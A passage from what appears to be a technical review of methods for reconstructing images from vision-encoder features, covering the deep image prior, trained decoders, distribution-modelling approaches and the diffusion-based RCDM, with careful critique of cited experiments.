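Ulyanov and colleagues inverted AlexNet at each layer from the first convolution to the class scores, using three priors: total variation, a decoder trained on other images, and the deep image prior (DIP). DIP gave much clearer pictures than total variation. The difference was largest at the first two fully connected layers, where total variation still gave noisy images and DIP often gave interpretable ones. The trained decoder's pictures tended towards an average image. Ulyanov and colleagues judged the DIP pictures to be in many ways at least as natural as the decoder's, "yet they are not biased by the learning process".

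They illustrate the comparison with one photograph and judge it by eye, so it is evidence about which picture is clearer, not which better reflects the features. The claim about bias is correct in an important respect, since a trained decoder may draw a typical beak because its training photographs contained many beaks, whereas DIP has no training photographs. The review *Image Modeling* (2026) lists this as a weakness because an untrained network supplies smoothness and local structure but no knowledge of what things look like. It is an advantage for studying an encoder, because if a recognisable beak appears in a DIP picture, the information almost certainly came from the features.

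However, a prior can favour some images over others without learning from any, and one source of this preference is the generator's design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, found that a deeper generator, with more upsampling between its layers, blurs fine textures. A wider, shallower one preserves them but more easily copies the noise in simple images. Skip connections make a deep generator behave more like a shallow one. With 1,280 channels per layer, Chakrabarty and Maji's generator usually fitted the fast wave first, reversing the normal order.

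The best stopping time depends on the generator and the image. Liu and colleagues compared simple upsampling, which copies the nearest value, with a version that smooths strongly. Smoothing more strongly raised the best step from 1,783 to 2,214 for images with coarse textures, and from 2,424 to 4,957 for images with fine textures. Alkhouri and colleagues removed noise from four photographs of cats, using the same generator, starting weights and optimiser, and found a different best step for each. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, also matters. When Ulyanov and colleagues used DIP to fill a large hole in a photograph, changing it changed what appeared in the hole.

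People usually choose these settings by trying them on images, as Scarlett and colleagues note, so data influences the prior even though the generator is untrained. *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising* (2026) proposes transferring settings between similar images. Tuning is harmless in photo repair if it brings the result closer to the clean original, but it is riskier in feature inversion, because settings that make reconstructions resemble the originals may do so by adding information that the features lack.

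These preferences make missing detail in a DIP picture hard to interpret. If a reconstructed dog has no visible fur, the encoder may have discarded the fur, or the search may have stopped before the generator produced it. *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2021) warns that upsampling can favour low frequencies too strongly and so delay wanted detail. Running the search for longer, or with a shallower generator, would help separate the two explanations. If fur then appears and the features match the target better, the encoder probably recorded the fur.

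DIP can also keep unwanted content. Chakrabarty and Maji added smooth, low-frequency noise to two photographs with a lot of fine detail. After 20 steps, the generator had reproduced the noise but not the detail, and after 500 steps it had reproduced both. It never produced the clean photograph. An error in an inversion could likewise remain as a broad patch that looks like part of the scene.

Texture can also spread from one part of a picture to another. When Ulyanov and colleagues used DIP to fill holes in photographs, the generator extended the surrounding textures into each hole. If an encoder discards the contents of a background patch surrounded by grass, DIP may fill it with grass, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the encoder recorded grass there.

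### Comparing supervised and self-supervised encoders

Comparing encoders is safer than interpreting a single reconstruction, because the same generator and settings can be used for every encoder. Two groups used DIP this way to study how training with labels affects what information a ResNet-50 keeps about an image. *Supervised* training teaches the network to predict human-assigned image labels, while *self-supervised* training uses no labels. In one common form of self-supervised training, *contrastive* learning, the network receives randomly cropped, rescaled and recoloured versions of each image. It learns to produce similar features for versions of the same image and different features for versions of different images.

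In *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) wanted to explain why contrastive encoders were a better starting point than supervised ones for detecting objects on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. The contrastive encoder scored 48.5 in average precision and the supervised one 46.2. Detectors built on the supervised encoder more often misplaced the box around an object.

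Zhao and colleagues inverted the 7 × 7 × 2,048 feature maps of one supervised encoder and three contrastive ones. The reconstructions from the contrastive encoders showed the whole scene, with objects at the right place and size, even though random cropping and rescaling in training should have made position and size less important. The supervised encoder's reconstructions lost large regions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training with labels concentrates the features on the parts of an object that distinguish its class, which makes the object's outline harder to find. The contrastive reconstructions had inaccurate hues, probably because training included random colour changes.

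They then tested the idea with a new form of supervised training. It pushes images of different classes apart but does not pull images of the same class together, so it does less to make the network discard what is particular to each image. The detection score was 48.8, compared with 48.5 for the contrastive encoder. This gain agrees with their account but is too small to support it strongly.

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, used DIP on a larger scale. They inverted 2,048 × 7 × 7 features from 13 self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, on images from 15 datasets, using 3,000 steps of Adam for each reconstruction. They compared the reconstructions with the originals by the squared error in each colour channel and by a perceptual distance, which compares the features that another trained network computes for the two images.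 All the encoders gave somewhat recognisable reconstructions.

By these measures, the supervised encoder's reconstructions were closer to the originals, with much cleaner colours, especially in the red and blue channels. Encoders that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also tended to give better reconstructions. The correlation between accuracy and perceptual distance was −0.69. The correlation with colour error was weaker, at −0.56 for red, −0.11 for green and −0.22 for blue. Ericsson and colleagues advise caution in using self-supervised features for tasks that depend on colour.

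The two studies seem to disagree about which kind of encoder preserves more of an image, perhaps partly because they looked for different things. Zhao and colleagues examined how much of the scene appeared, and a reconstruction can show the whole scene in the wrong colours. Ericsson and colleagues used a perceptual distance that may penalise wrong colours heavily. It also relies on VGG, a network usually trained with labels, which may be more sensitive to the content that supervised encoders keep. Neither study shows which kind of encoder preserves more information overall.

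They agree about colour, and the evidence there is better because it covers many encoders and random recolouring during training is a plausible cause. But poor colour in a reconstruction does not prove that the features contain no information about hue. If hue affects the features only weakly, its gradients are small, and a search of 3,000 steps may barely adjust it. Changing the hue of the original photograph and measuring how much its features change would test this directly.

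### Recovering photographs from noisy features

Onoo and colleagues used DIP to measure how much noise they could add to a photograph's features before inversion failed. They chose it over trained generators because those might introduce content from their training data. Each search ran for 10,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero.

They measured the noise by the correlation distance c between the original and the noisy features, which depends on the noise variance σ² and the variance of the features:

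c ≈ 1 − 1 / √(1 + σ² / Var(h))

Inversion of VGG19's lower and middle layers still worked when noise moved the features a distance of 0.7 from the originals, at which point the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. Inversion also worked with heavily perturbed features from the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, but in CLIP it worked only with those from the lower layers.

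DIP removes noise from photographs, so it might have done much of this itself. To check, Onoo and colleagues left out the encoder, added noise directly to the pixels and used DIP to reconstruct the photograph. They compared the largest distance at which the result stayed within 0.1 of the original. The middle column of the table follows from VGG19's design.

| Target | Numbers relative to the input | Largest distance with recovery |
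|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no encoder | 1 | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first block | 21 | 0.81 |
| Second block | 11 | 0.78 |
| Third block | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| Fourth block | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| Fifth block | 0.67 | 0.11 |

DIP alone tolerated a distance of 0.32, at which the noise has slightly more variance than the photograph. The first three blocks tolerated far more, so DIP cannot account for their results by itself. Redundancy can explain these results, since the first block, for example, has 21 numbers for every input value, and random errors in so many numbers largely cancel out. The comparison is inconclusive for the fourth block, because its score varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.30.

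Onoo and colleagues report that their findings also held with plain pixel updates. This is the stronger check for the lower layers because it removes the generator's bias toward smooth images. They published results of this check only for VGG19, so it is unclear how much DIP contributed to the results for the two transformers.

DIP searches on the larger of the two CLIP models were unstable and often ended in an image of one uniform colour, whichever layer supplied the features. The searches probably got stuck, perhaps because Onoo and colleagues used the same learning rate for every vision model. CLIP's features are unlikely to contain only an average colour, because the model begins by turning each patch of 588 pixel values into 1,024 numbers, which gives its early layers ample room for detail. The re-encoding check would show whether the uniform image belongs to the pre-image.

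### Do zero scores for noise come from the encoder?

Onoo and colleagues call the largest distance at which an image can be recovered its *representation size*, and they suggest that it reflects how well a network has learned to handle that image. Eight photographs that VGG19 classified correctly had larger sizes than eight that it misclassified, mainly in the later layers. Four images of pure random noise had a size of zero at every layer.

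The comparison between photographs is small, but DIP should treat the two groups fairly similarly unless one contains more fine texture. The comparison with noise is much harder to interpret, because DIP is slow to produce noise whatever the encoder does. A score of zero means that recovery failed even at the smallest perturbation, a distance of 0.1, but it does not show whether the search could recover the noise image from its unperturbed features.

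In the deep layers, the encoder may well be responsible, because VGG19 repeatedly merges neighbouring positions and probably destroys much of the pixel-level detail that distinguishes one noise image from another. That explanation is weak for the first layer, which computes 64 numbers at each position from a small neighbourhood of pixels. Even after ReLU sets many of these to zero, enough should remain to determine most of a noise image. A result of zero at this layer therefore suggests that DIP failed to reconstruct an image that the features still largely determined.

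Two controls would separate the explanations. The first inverts the features of the noise images by adjusting pixels directly, since that search has no preference for smoothness. The second gives DIP the clean noise image as the target, with no encoder, for the same 10,000 steps. If DIP still cannot reproduce the image, the zero scores are not evidence about VGG19.

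## Training a decoder to reconstruct the input

A trained decoder reconstructs an image in one pass from any representation a given encoder produces, whereas a search has to start over for every image. The decoder's prior comes from the photographs used in training.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of photographs through the encoder and pair each photograph x with its features h.
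2. Freeze the encoder, so that only the decoder's weights can change.
3. Feed h to the decoder g and measure how far its output g(h) is from x.
4. Adjust the decoder's weights to reduce this error, and repeat over the whole collection.

The usual objective is the average squared error in the pixels:

minimise over the weights of g: average of ‖x − g(h)‖²

Training the decoder does not require backpropagating through the encoder, so the method also works for encoders that have no useful gradients. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) applies it to local binary patterns, an older image description that records only whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel.

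### Why the best answer is an average

Suppose that the features leave one pixel undetermined. Among photographs with these features, the pixel is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A decoder that outputs c has an average squared error of

½c² + ½(1 − c)²

If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a decoder that outputs either value is right half the time and has an average squared error of 0.5. Outputting 0.5 is never right, but its squared error is always 0.25, the lowest possible average. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards grey.

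The same holds for whole images. Let m be the average of all photographs with features h, weighted by how often each occurs. For any output c,

average of ‖x − c‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

The decoder cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when c = m. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this optimum the *expected pre-image*.

Such averages look blurry. If the features show that a black area meets a white one but leave five equally likely positions for the edge, the average is a ramp that rises from black (0) to white (1) in steps of 0.2. The less precisely the features locate the edge, the wider the ramp.

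A grey pixel in a reconstruction may mean that every photograph compatible with the features is grey there, or that half are black and half are white. A decoder that is too small or poorly trained also produces blur. Sharp detail is ambiguous too, because it shows only that the training photographs with similar features agree on that detail, which the features themselves may not record.

Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG features, which describe edges, from greyscale images and trained a decoder to produce the colour originals. The features contained no colour information, yet the decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. It left some people grey and sometimes produced the wrong colour. Decoders for two other colourless descriptions usually produced the same colours, as expected if the colours came from the training photographs they shared.

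### Colours from class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, using the ImageNet training photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals, but gradually lost fine detail as the layers got deeper. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. Even from the 1,000 class scores, the decoder recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects.

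Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search had produced sharper pictures from these deep layers, but with the parts rearranged and the colours wrong. The two results are compatible. If an object's position affects the features only slightly, a search can match the features closely with the object in the wrong place, while a decoder can learn to infer the position from that slight effect.

Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photographed red apple to make green and blue versions, and the decoder recovered the colour from the class scores. Blue apples are rare enough that the colour must have come from the features, whereas with HOG the decoder had supplied typical colours. Most of the information was in the low scores, since setting the five highest to zero did little harm to the reconstruction. The class probabilities, which the network computes from these scores, therefore reveal much more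 than the predicted class.

For the first fully connected layer, they also replaced every non-zero feature with the same positive number. The reconstructions hardly changed, so the decoder was relying mainly on which units were active.

### Sharper pictures, and what sharpness stops meaning

Squared pixel error is a poor measure of visual similarity. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes. Shifting the pattern by one stripe makes every pixel wrong by 1, whereas a plain grey image is wrong by 0.5 everywhere. The grey image therefore has the lower error, although the shifted stripes look much more like the original.

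They therefore trained decoders on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_feat ‖C(g(h)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(g(h)) + λ_img ‖g(h) − x‖²

The first term, a *perceptual loss*, measures the distance between the reconstruction and the original in the features of a fixed network C. It allows small shifts but penalises missing texture. The second is an *adversarial loss*. Another network, D, learns alongside the decoder to estimate the probability that an image is a real photograph, and the decoder learns to raise that probability for its reconstructions. The third is the earlier pixel error, which made training more stable.

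Without the adversarial loss, the decoder produced noisy pictures. With only the perceptual loss removed, the pictures were sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph, because any realistic picture that roughly fits the blurred average satisfies the two remaining terms.

The table gives their errors for AlexNet's first fully connected layer. An error of 100% equals the average distance between two different test images, or between their features.

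| Method | Image error | Feature error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with total variation | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder, three losses, AlexNet as C | 55% | 48% |
| Decoder, three losses, video-trained network as C | 51% | 57% |

The pixel-loss decoder comes closest to the original image but does very badly on the re-encoding check. An average of many photographs usually isn't in the pre-image, because AlexNet computes different features for the blurred average than for the sharp photographs. The sharper decoders match the features better. Part of that gain comes from using AlexNet as C, which directly rewards similar AlexNet features, but using a network trained on video as C also reduced the error to 57%. The features of all three decoders' images remain much further from the target than those of the images found by the search.

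When the loss penalises blur, the decoder has to produce specific values even where the features don't determine them. An adversarial loss favours 0 or 1 over grey for an undetermined pixel, so the viewer cannot tell which sharp pixels the features determined. One of the reconstructions from AlexNet's last two layers showed dogs where the photograph had none.

Recent decoders have the same problem in a less visible form. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for frozen encoders with pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses, to build image generators. They judged reconstructions by *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of a whole set of reconstructions with those of the originals, with lower scores being better. Reconstructions from DINOv2 scored 0.49, against 0.62 for SD-VAE, an autoencoder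 whose encoder and decoder were trained together to reconstruct images.

FID compares the set of reconstructions with the set of originals, while peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares each reconstruction with its own original. In *HiRAE* (2026), a decoder on DINOv2's last layer has an FID of 0.570 and a PSNR of 18.80 decibels, while SD-VAE has an FID of 0.610 and a PSNR of 26.90 decibels. The DINOv2 reconstructions are thus slightly more realistic as a set, but they have more than six times the squared error.

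### One decoder design for many encoders

Allakhverdov and colleagues went back to plain squared error and used it to compare modern vision transformers. Their decoder has four transformer blocks, in which every position can use information from every other, followed by layers that enlarge the grid to the size of the image. For each encoder, they trained a new decoder on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and kept 4,000 others for validation. They scaled the features at each position to length 1 because CLIP-like encoders produce some extreme lengths. This removes any information stored in the lengths before the decoder receives the features.

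Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP is trained only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 is also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of images, and match its own output on other views of an image. To score a reconstruction, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's, using CLIP in one test and SigLIP2 in another.

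SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four input sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels, and with both scoring models. The agreement between scoring models matters because SigLIP2's scores could be biased towards its own features. The largest p-value was 0.00022, but the tests account only for variation between images, not for how much the scores would change if the decoders were retrained.

Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that training on image-based tasks preserves more visual information. That is the most likely explanation, because the two feature maps are the same size and the decoders have the same design. But the comparison doesn't show which of the added tasks was responsible. The training data also differed somewhat, since SigLIP learned from English captions and SigLIP2 from captions in many languages.

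They then ranked a wider group of encoders. Those with good reconstructions included InternViT, the 512-pixel SigLIP2, and SAM, a model that outlines objects. The feature maps in the wider group differ greatly in size.

| Encoder | Input width | Feature map | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CLIP versions | 224 | 14 × 14 × 768 | 150,528 |
| SigLIP2, largest input | 512 | 32 × 32 × 768 | 786,432 |
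| InternViT | 448 | 32 × 32 × 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| DINOv2 | 518 | 37 × 37 × 768 | 1,051,392 |
| SAM | 1,024 | 64 × 64 × 768 | 3,145,728 |

SAM's representation of a scene contains 21 times as many numbers as CLIP's. Its input also has 21 times as many pixels, but enlarging an ordinary photograph adds little detail, so each patch becomes easier to describe. The scoring models work at about 224 and 256 pixels, so SAM's reconstruction has to be shrunk considerably before it is scored, which hides small errors. The ranking is useful for choosing an encoder to use as released, but it can't show that SAM's training preserves more information than CLIP's.

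### Swapping colours by changing the features

Allakhverdov and colleagues also used their decoder to study how the features represent colour. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels of each, and computed SigLIP2's features for both versions. Next they looked for a single matrix Q that turns the original features f at every position into the features f* of the swapped image:

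minimise over Q: sum of ‖Qf − f*‖², with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition makes Q *orthogonal*, meaning it preserves lengths and angles. The second makes Q its own inverse, because swapping red and blue twice restores the photograph. Q therefore leaves some directions in feature space unchanged and reverses the others. The paper calls this a rotation, though "reflection" is more precise.

For new photographs, the decoder produced almost the same picture from Qf as from the features of the photograph with its channels swapped. When Allakhverdov and colleagues dropped both conditions and fitted an unrestricted matrix, most of its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches particular directions, still lay near 1 or −1. These eigenvalues are better evidence than the pictures, because the fitting did not force the matrix to behave like a reflection.

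The decoder was not used to find Q, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the decoder's training. Qf and f* could still differ in ways the decoder ignores, even when the pictures look similar, so it would also be useful to compare the two sets of features directly.

A related experiment fitted a matrix that turns the features of greyscale photographs into those of colour ones. It gave plausible colours to skin, grass and sky. The matrix supplied typical colours, much as the HOG decoder had done, so a correct green is not evidence that the greyscale features encoded it.

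### Encoder, feature map or decoder?

A poor reconstruction may mean that the encoder discarded some detail, that the chosen layer is too small to hold it, or that the decoder failed to use it. Several experiments vary one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the effect of size by training AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's. The layers stayed the same size, but the error fell sharply, and reconstructions from the fifth convolution became almost perfect. Much of the reconstruction error with the original AlexNet therefore came from its training as a classifier. Zheng and colleagues varied size directly by using versions of DINOv2 with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per position, and FID stayed between 0.49 and 0.52. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) reports a perceptual distance to the original of 0.255 for the 768-number version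 and 0.266 for the 1,024-number version, so the extra numbers did not help by that measure either.

The choice of layer matters more. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, averaged the features of all 23 layers they used from DINOv3-L, a newer relative of DINOv2. Averaging leaves the feature map the same size. The reconstructions reached 27.04 decibels, 4.5 more than with the last seven layers alone, and the five earliest layers contributed most. Earlier layers can thus contain detail that is missing from the last layer or hard to extract from it. Allakhverdov and colleagues inverted the last layer.

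Making the decoder bigger can have little effect. *DINO-Tok* (2025) more than doubled the size of a decoder for DINO's last-layer features, from 125 to 268 million weights, and gained only 0.12 decibels. Giving the smaller decoder features from several layers gained more than 5 decibels. Training data had a larger effect than size in *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026), where a decoder for the combined DINOv3-L layers scored 26.8 decibels after training on ImageNet and 29.1 after training on more general images. The encoder was the same both times, so the whole difference came from the decoder's training.

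How a decoder is trained can also distort tests of individual layers. When Du and colleagues left one early layer out of the average, the score fell by up to 3 decibels. With a decoder trained on random subsets of layers, it fell by less than 0.5 decibels. So most of the original drop came from giving the decoder a kind of input it hadn't seen in training, rather than from losing information unique to that layer.

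Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, control for the encoder's architecture by replacing its trained weights with random ones. They took one convolutional layer at a time and reconstructed small patches of its input from its output. Their basic decoder was linear, and they scored it by the share of the patches' variance it recovered. Averaged over layers, the decoder recovered more variance with random weights than with trained weights in 10 of 13 networks, though usually by a small margin. A good reconstruction is therefore not necessarily a result of the encoder's training.

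The number of values in a layer also predicted recovery poorly here. Four layers in one stage of ResNet-50 had identical dimensions, but the decoder recovered 52%, 85%, 52% and 38% of the variance. The best predictor was the ratio of the number of independent directions in which the incoming patches varied to the number of outputs. Where this ratio was above one, larger decoders generally kept recovering more, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds. The choice of decoder had less effect on comparisons, and changed whether trained or random weights scored higher in only 2 of 20 cases.

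Unlike the wider ranking, the comparison of SigLIP with SigLIP2 meets these standards well, because the architecture, map size, decoder design and decoder training data all match.

### From one average to a distribution

A single reconstruction, blurred or sharp, can't show the range of images that fit the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding random noise to the decoder along with the features, but nothing in their loss would have made the decoder use it.

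Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, replaced the decoder with a model of the whole distribution p(x | h). It produces an image one pixel at a time, giving probabilities for each pixel based on the features and the pixels already drawn:

p(x | h) = p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | x₁, h) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, h) · …

Training maximises the probability p that the decoder assigns to the real images given their representations. Training with squared error is the special case in which p is a bell curve of fixed width around one image. If the representation leaves a pixel equally likely to be 0 or 1, a decoder without this restriction can learn both possibilities and draw a sharp value each time.

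The benefit was clear for a classifier of handwritten digits that had been shifted, rotated and scaled at random. One version pooled its features over all positions. A squared-error decoder produced only a smudge from these features, which suggested that they kept little information about the digit. Samples from p(x | h) showed sharp digits in many places, all with the original's style and rotation. The features had lost the digit's position but kept its style and rotation, and the squared-error decoder produced a smudge because it averaged over the possible positions.

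The model also gives a lower bound on the information that the features hold about the image:

I(x; h) ≥ H(x) + average of log p(x | h)

H(x) is the uncertainty about an image before anyone sees its features. A poor model gives a low bound, so the bound, like a reconstruction score, partly depends on the quality of the model. The samples were not always faithful. For a deep layer of a classifier of small colour photographs, the features of the best of ten samples were farther from the target (a distance of 0.579) than those of the nearest training photograph (0.528).

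Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, separated the information in the features h from the information they omit. They first trained an autoencoder to compress each image into a short code z̄ and rebuild the image from it. An invertible network t then converts the code into v = t(z̄ | h). Training makes v look like standard random noise whatever h is, so that v contains only what h lacks. To sample an image, the method draws v from this noise, runs t backwards given h to obtain a code, and decodes it. Redrawing v while keeping h fixed shows which properties of the image stay the same and which vary.

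Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. Pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, as expected if the network identifies people from any angle. Glasses remained in place at every layer. The autoencoder or its training faces might have caused this, so a second experiment is important. In it, they edited individual attributes of face images and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. The output was particularly sensitive to glasses, which suggests that the network may fail to recognise people who put on a pair.

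Their comparison on AlexNet also shows that a direct decoder can fail badly to recover information that is still present. With the method of Dosovitskiy and Brox, FID was 36.1 for reconstructions from the class scores and 352.6 for reconstructions from the network's final output, which is those scores converted to probabilities. The conversion discards only a constant added to all the scores, but it leaves most of the values very close to zero. With the invertible network, the FIDs were 26.4 and 27.4, respectively. Later work also aims to sample from p(x | h), using diffusion models.

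## Sampling many images from one representation with a diffusion model

A diffusion model draws a different sharp image from p(x | h) each time it runs. It starts from random noise and gradually removes it, with the representation h influencing every step. Bordes and colleagues used this idea to build an inversion method called the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM), and used it to compare what encoders keep when trained with and without labels.

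### Adding noise and learning to predict it

Most diffusion models follow the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. A fixed procedure first ruins a photograph in many small steps. Step t shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds random noise of variance β_t. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. A single formula gives the result of the first t steps:

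x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the photograph, ε is an array of standard random noise, and a_t is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t). With their schedule, the two weights are:

| Step t | Weight on the photograph | Weight on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

A network ε_θ then learns to identify the noise:

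1. Take a photograph x₀ and pick a random step t.
2. Draw noise ε and compute the noisy image x_t.
3. Give x_t and t to the network, which outputs a guess at ε.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², and repeat with another photograph.

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out that the network predicts all the noise accumulated up to step t. The formula for x_t can be solved for the clean photograph x₀, so an estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the photograph.

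The method's derivation gives each step its own weight in the loss. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights, which shifted the emphasis of training to the noisier, harder steps. On a standard set of small photographs, this improved FID from 13.51 to 3.17 but made the model's estimated probabilities for real images very slightly worse. Training without the weights, which is the usual recipe, thus favours good-looking samples over the most accurate probabilities.

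### Generating an image

Generation starts from an image of pure noise, x₁₀₀₀, and applies the following update until it reaches x₀:

x_{t−1} = [ x_t − β_t ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − a_t) ] / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

The bracket subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, and the division reverses the shrinking. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, except at the final step. Setting σ_t² equal to β_t works well.

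Like the decoders in the previous section, this network trains on squared error, which is minimized by predicting an average. That is why the decoders produced blur. This network's guess at the clean photograph is also an average, but only over photographs that could have produced the noisy image x_t. Suppose again that a pixel is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and that its noisy value is 0.9. At step 1,000 that value carries almost no information about the pixel, so the best guess is 0.50. At step 250 the best guess is 0.69, and at step 50 it is above 0.999.

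Each update moves the pixel only slightly towards the current guess. While the guesses are still vague, the random noise pushes the pixel towards 0 or 1. Later guesses reinforce that direction, and the pixel ends up close to one of the two values. A run that starts from different noise may end up at the other.

### Conditioning on a representation

To draw images that fit a particular representation, the network receives h = f(x₀) as a third input during training. It then minimises

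E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, h)‖²

where E stands for the average over photographs, steps and noise. At step 1,000 the noisy image is almost useless, so the network can lower its error there only by using h. Suppose that the pixel is 1 in 90% of the photographs with representation h. The best guess at step 1,000 is then 0.90 instead of 0.50. If the network makes the best guess at every step and the steps are small enough, about nine samples in ten will end with the pixel at 1. The samples then follow p(x | h).

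Real training data makes this harder than in the example. Bordes and colleagues note that a detailed representation h usually belongs to a single photograph in the collection, whereas a class label such as "dog" comes with many. The network therefore has to learn the range of images for one h from photographs with similar representations. If it memorised which photograph goes with each h instead, it would return the same photograph every time, and the encoder would appear to have discarded nothing.

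### How RCDM uses the 2,048 numbers

RCDM adapts a denoising network by Dhariwal and Nichol, which shrinks the grid of positions in stages, enlarges it again, and applies blocks of convolutions at each size. The pooled vector of a ResNet-50 enters this network in three steps:

1. A fully connected layer reduces the 2,048 numbers to 512.
2. In each block, *conditional batch normalisation* computes a scale γ and a shift δ for every channel from those 512 numbers.
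3. The layer standardises the channel's values u, using their mean m and standard deviation s, and outputs γ(h) · (u − m)/s + δ(h).

Ordinary batch normalisation uses the same formula with one learned scale and shift per channel for all images. In RCDM, the representation can strengthen one channel and suppress another. It does so equally at every position, so the denoising network itself has to turn any information about layout into an arrangement of pixels. (Feature maps call for a different kind of conditioning.)

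Reducing h to 512 numbers could also lose information. If it does, the lost property will vary between samples, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the encoder discarded it. Bordes and colleagues tried a second design that adds a reduced version of h to the signal for the step number, and the samples looked much the same. Since that design also reduces h, the comparison does not rule out a loss.

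RCDM keeps the encoder frozen and uses neither labels nor the encoder's gradients. This makes the re-encoding check more informative for RCDM than for a pixel search. A pixel search minimises the feature mismatch directly and can do so with a faint adversarial pattern. RCDM never computes that mismatch in training or sampling, so it has no direct way to find such patterns.

Each representation needs its own RCDM, because the 2,048 numbers from one encoder have no fixed relation to those from another. Bordes and colleagues therefore trained a new generator for each encoder and layer. A difference between two sets of samples may come from the generators rather than the representations, although using the same design and training photographs makes this less likely.

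Other researchers have also used the method. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) used it to visualise a new encoder's averaged output, training each RCDM for 300,000 iterations. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) conditioned its diffusion models on 768 numbers from a DINO encoder and denoised a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. It trained one model on churches and another on celebrity faces.

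### The reading rule

Bordes and colleagues generate several samples from the same h, each with different noise. They treat whatever stays constant across the samples as encoded in h and whatever varies as discarded. Under this rule, if every sample shows a brown dog facing left, but some show it on a beach and others on a sofa, then h encodes the dog, its colour and its direction but not the background.

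The rule is less reliable with few samples, because a property that is merely common can easily look constant. If a property appears in 90% of the images that RCDM would generate for some h, three samples will all show it 73% of the time, and seven will all show it 48% of the time. A property can also stay constant because of the generator's training photographs, regardless of what the encoder recorded.

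Variation among the samples is usually easier to interpret. If samples with different backgrounds all pass the re-encoding check, the encoder gives them nearly the same features.

### Do the samples match the target representation?

To run the re-encoding check on a sample, Bordes and colleagues sorted 50,000 ImageNet validation images by how close their representations were to the sample's. The *rank* is the original image's position in that list, so a rank of 1 means that no other image was closer. *Mean rank* is the average rank over all samples. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, which is at most 1.

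Occasional large failures affect the mean rank more than the MRR. Ranks of 1, 1, 1 and 17 have a mean of 5 and an MRR of 0.76, while four ranks of 5 have the same mean but an MRR of 0.20.

| Encoder | Mean rank | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The first four are self-supervised methods, and the original image almost always ranked first for them. For the supervised encoder, an MRR of 0.69 means that the original ranked first in more than a third of cases, but it must sometimes have ranked far down the list.

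Bordes and colleagues attribute the gap to how the encoders arrange images in feature space. Supervised training gives images of the same class similar representations, so each image has close neighbours, and a small error in a sample can make one of them rank ahead of the original. Self-supervised training, they argue, pushes different images further apart.

The first half of this explanation is convincing. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and a mean rank of 5.65 is what one would expect if samples usually landed among images of the right class but not always nearest the right photograph. The second half fits the table less well. Of these methods, only SimCLR explicitly pushes the representations of different images apart, yet its mean rank is the worst of the four. DINO and Barlow Twins use other means to avoid giving all images the same representation.

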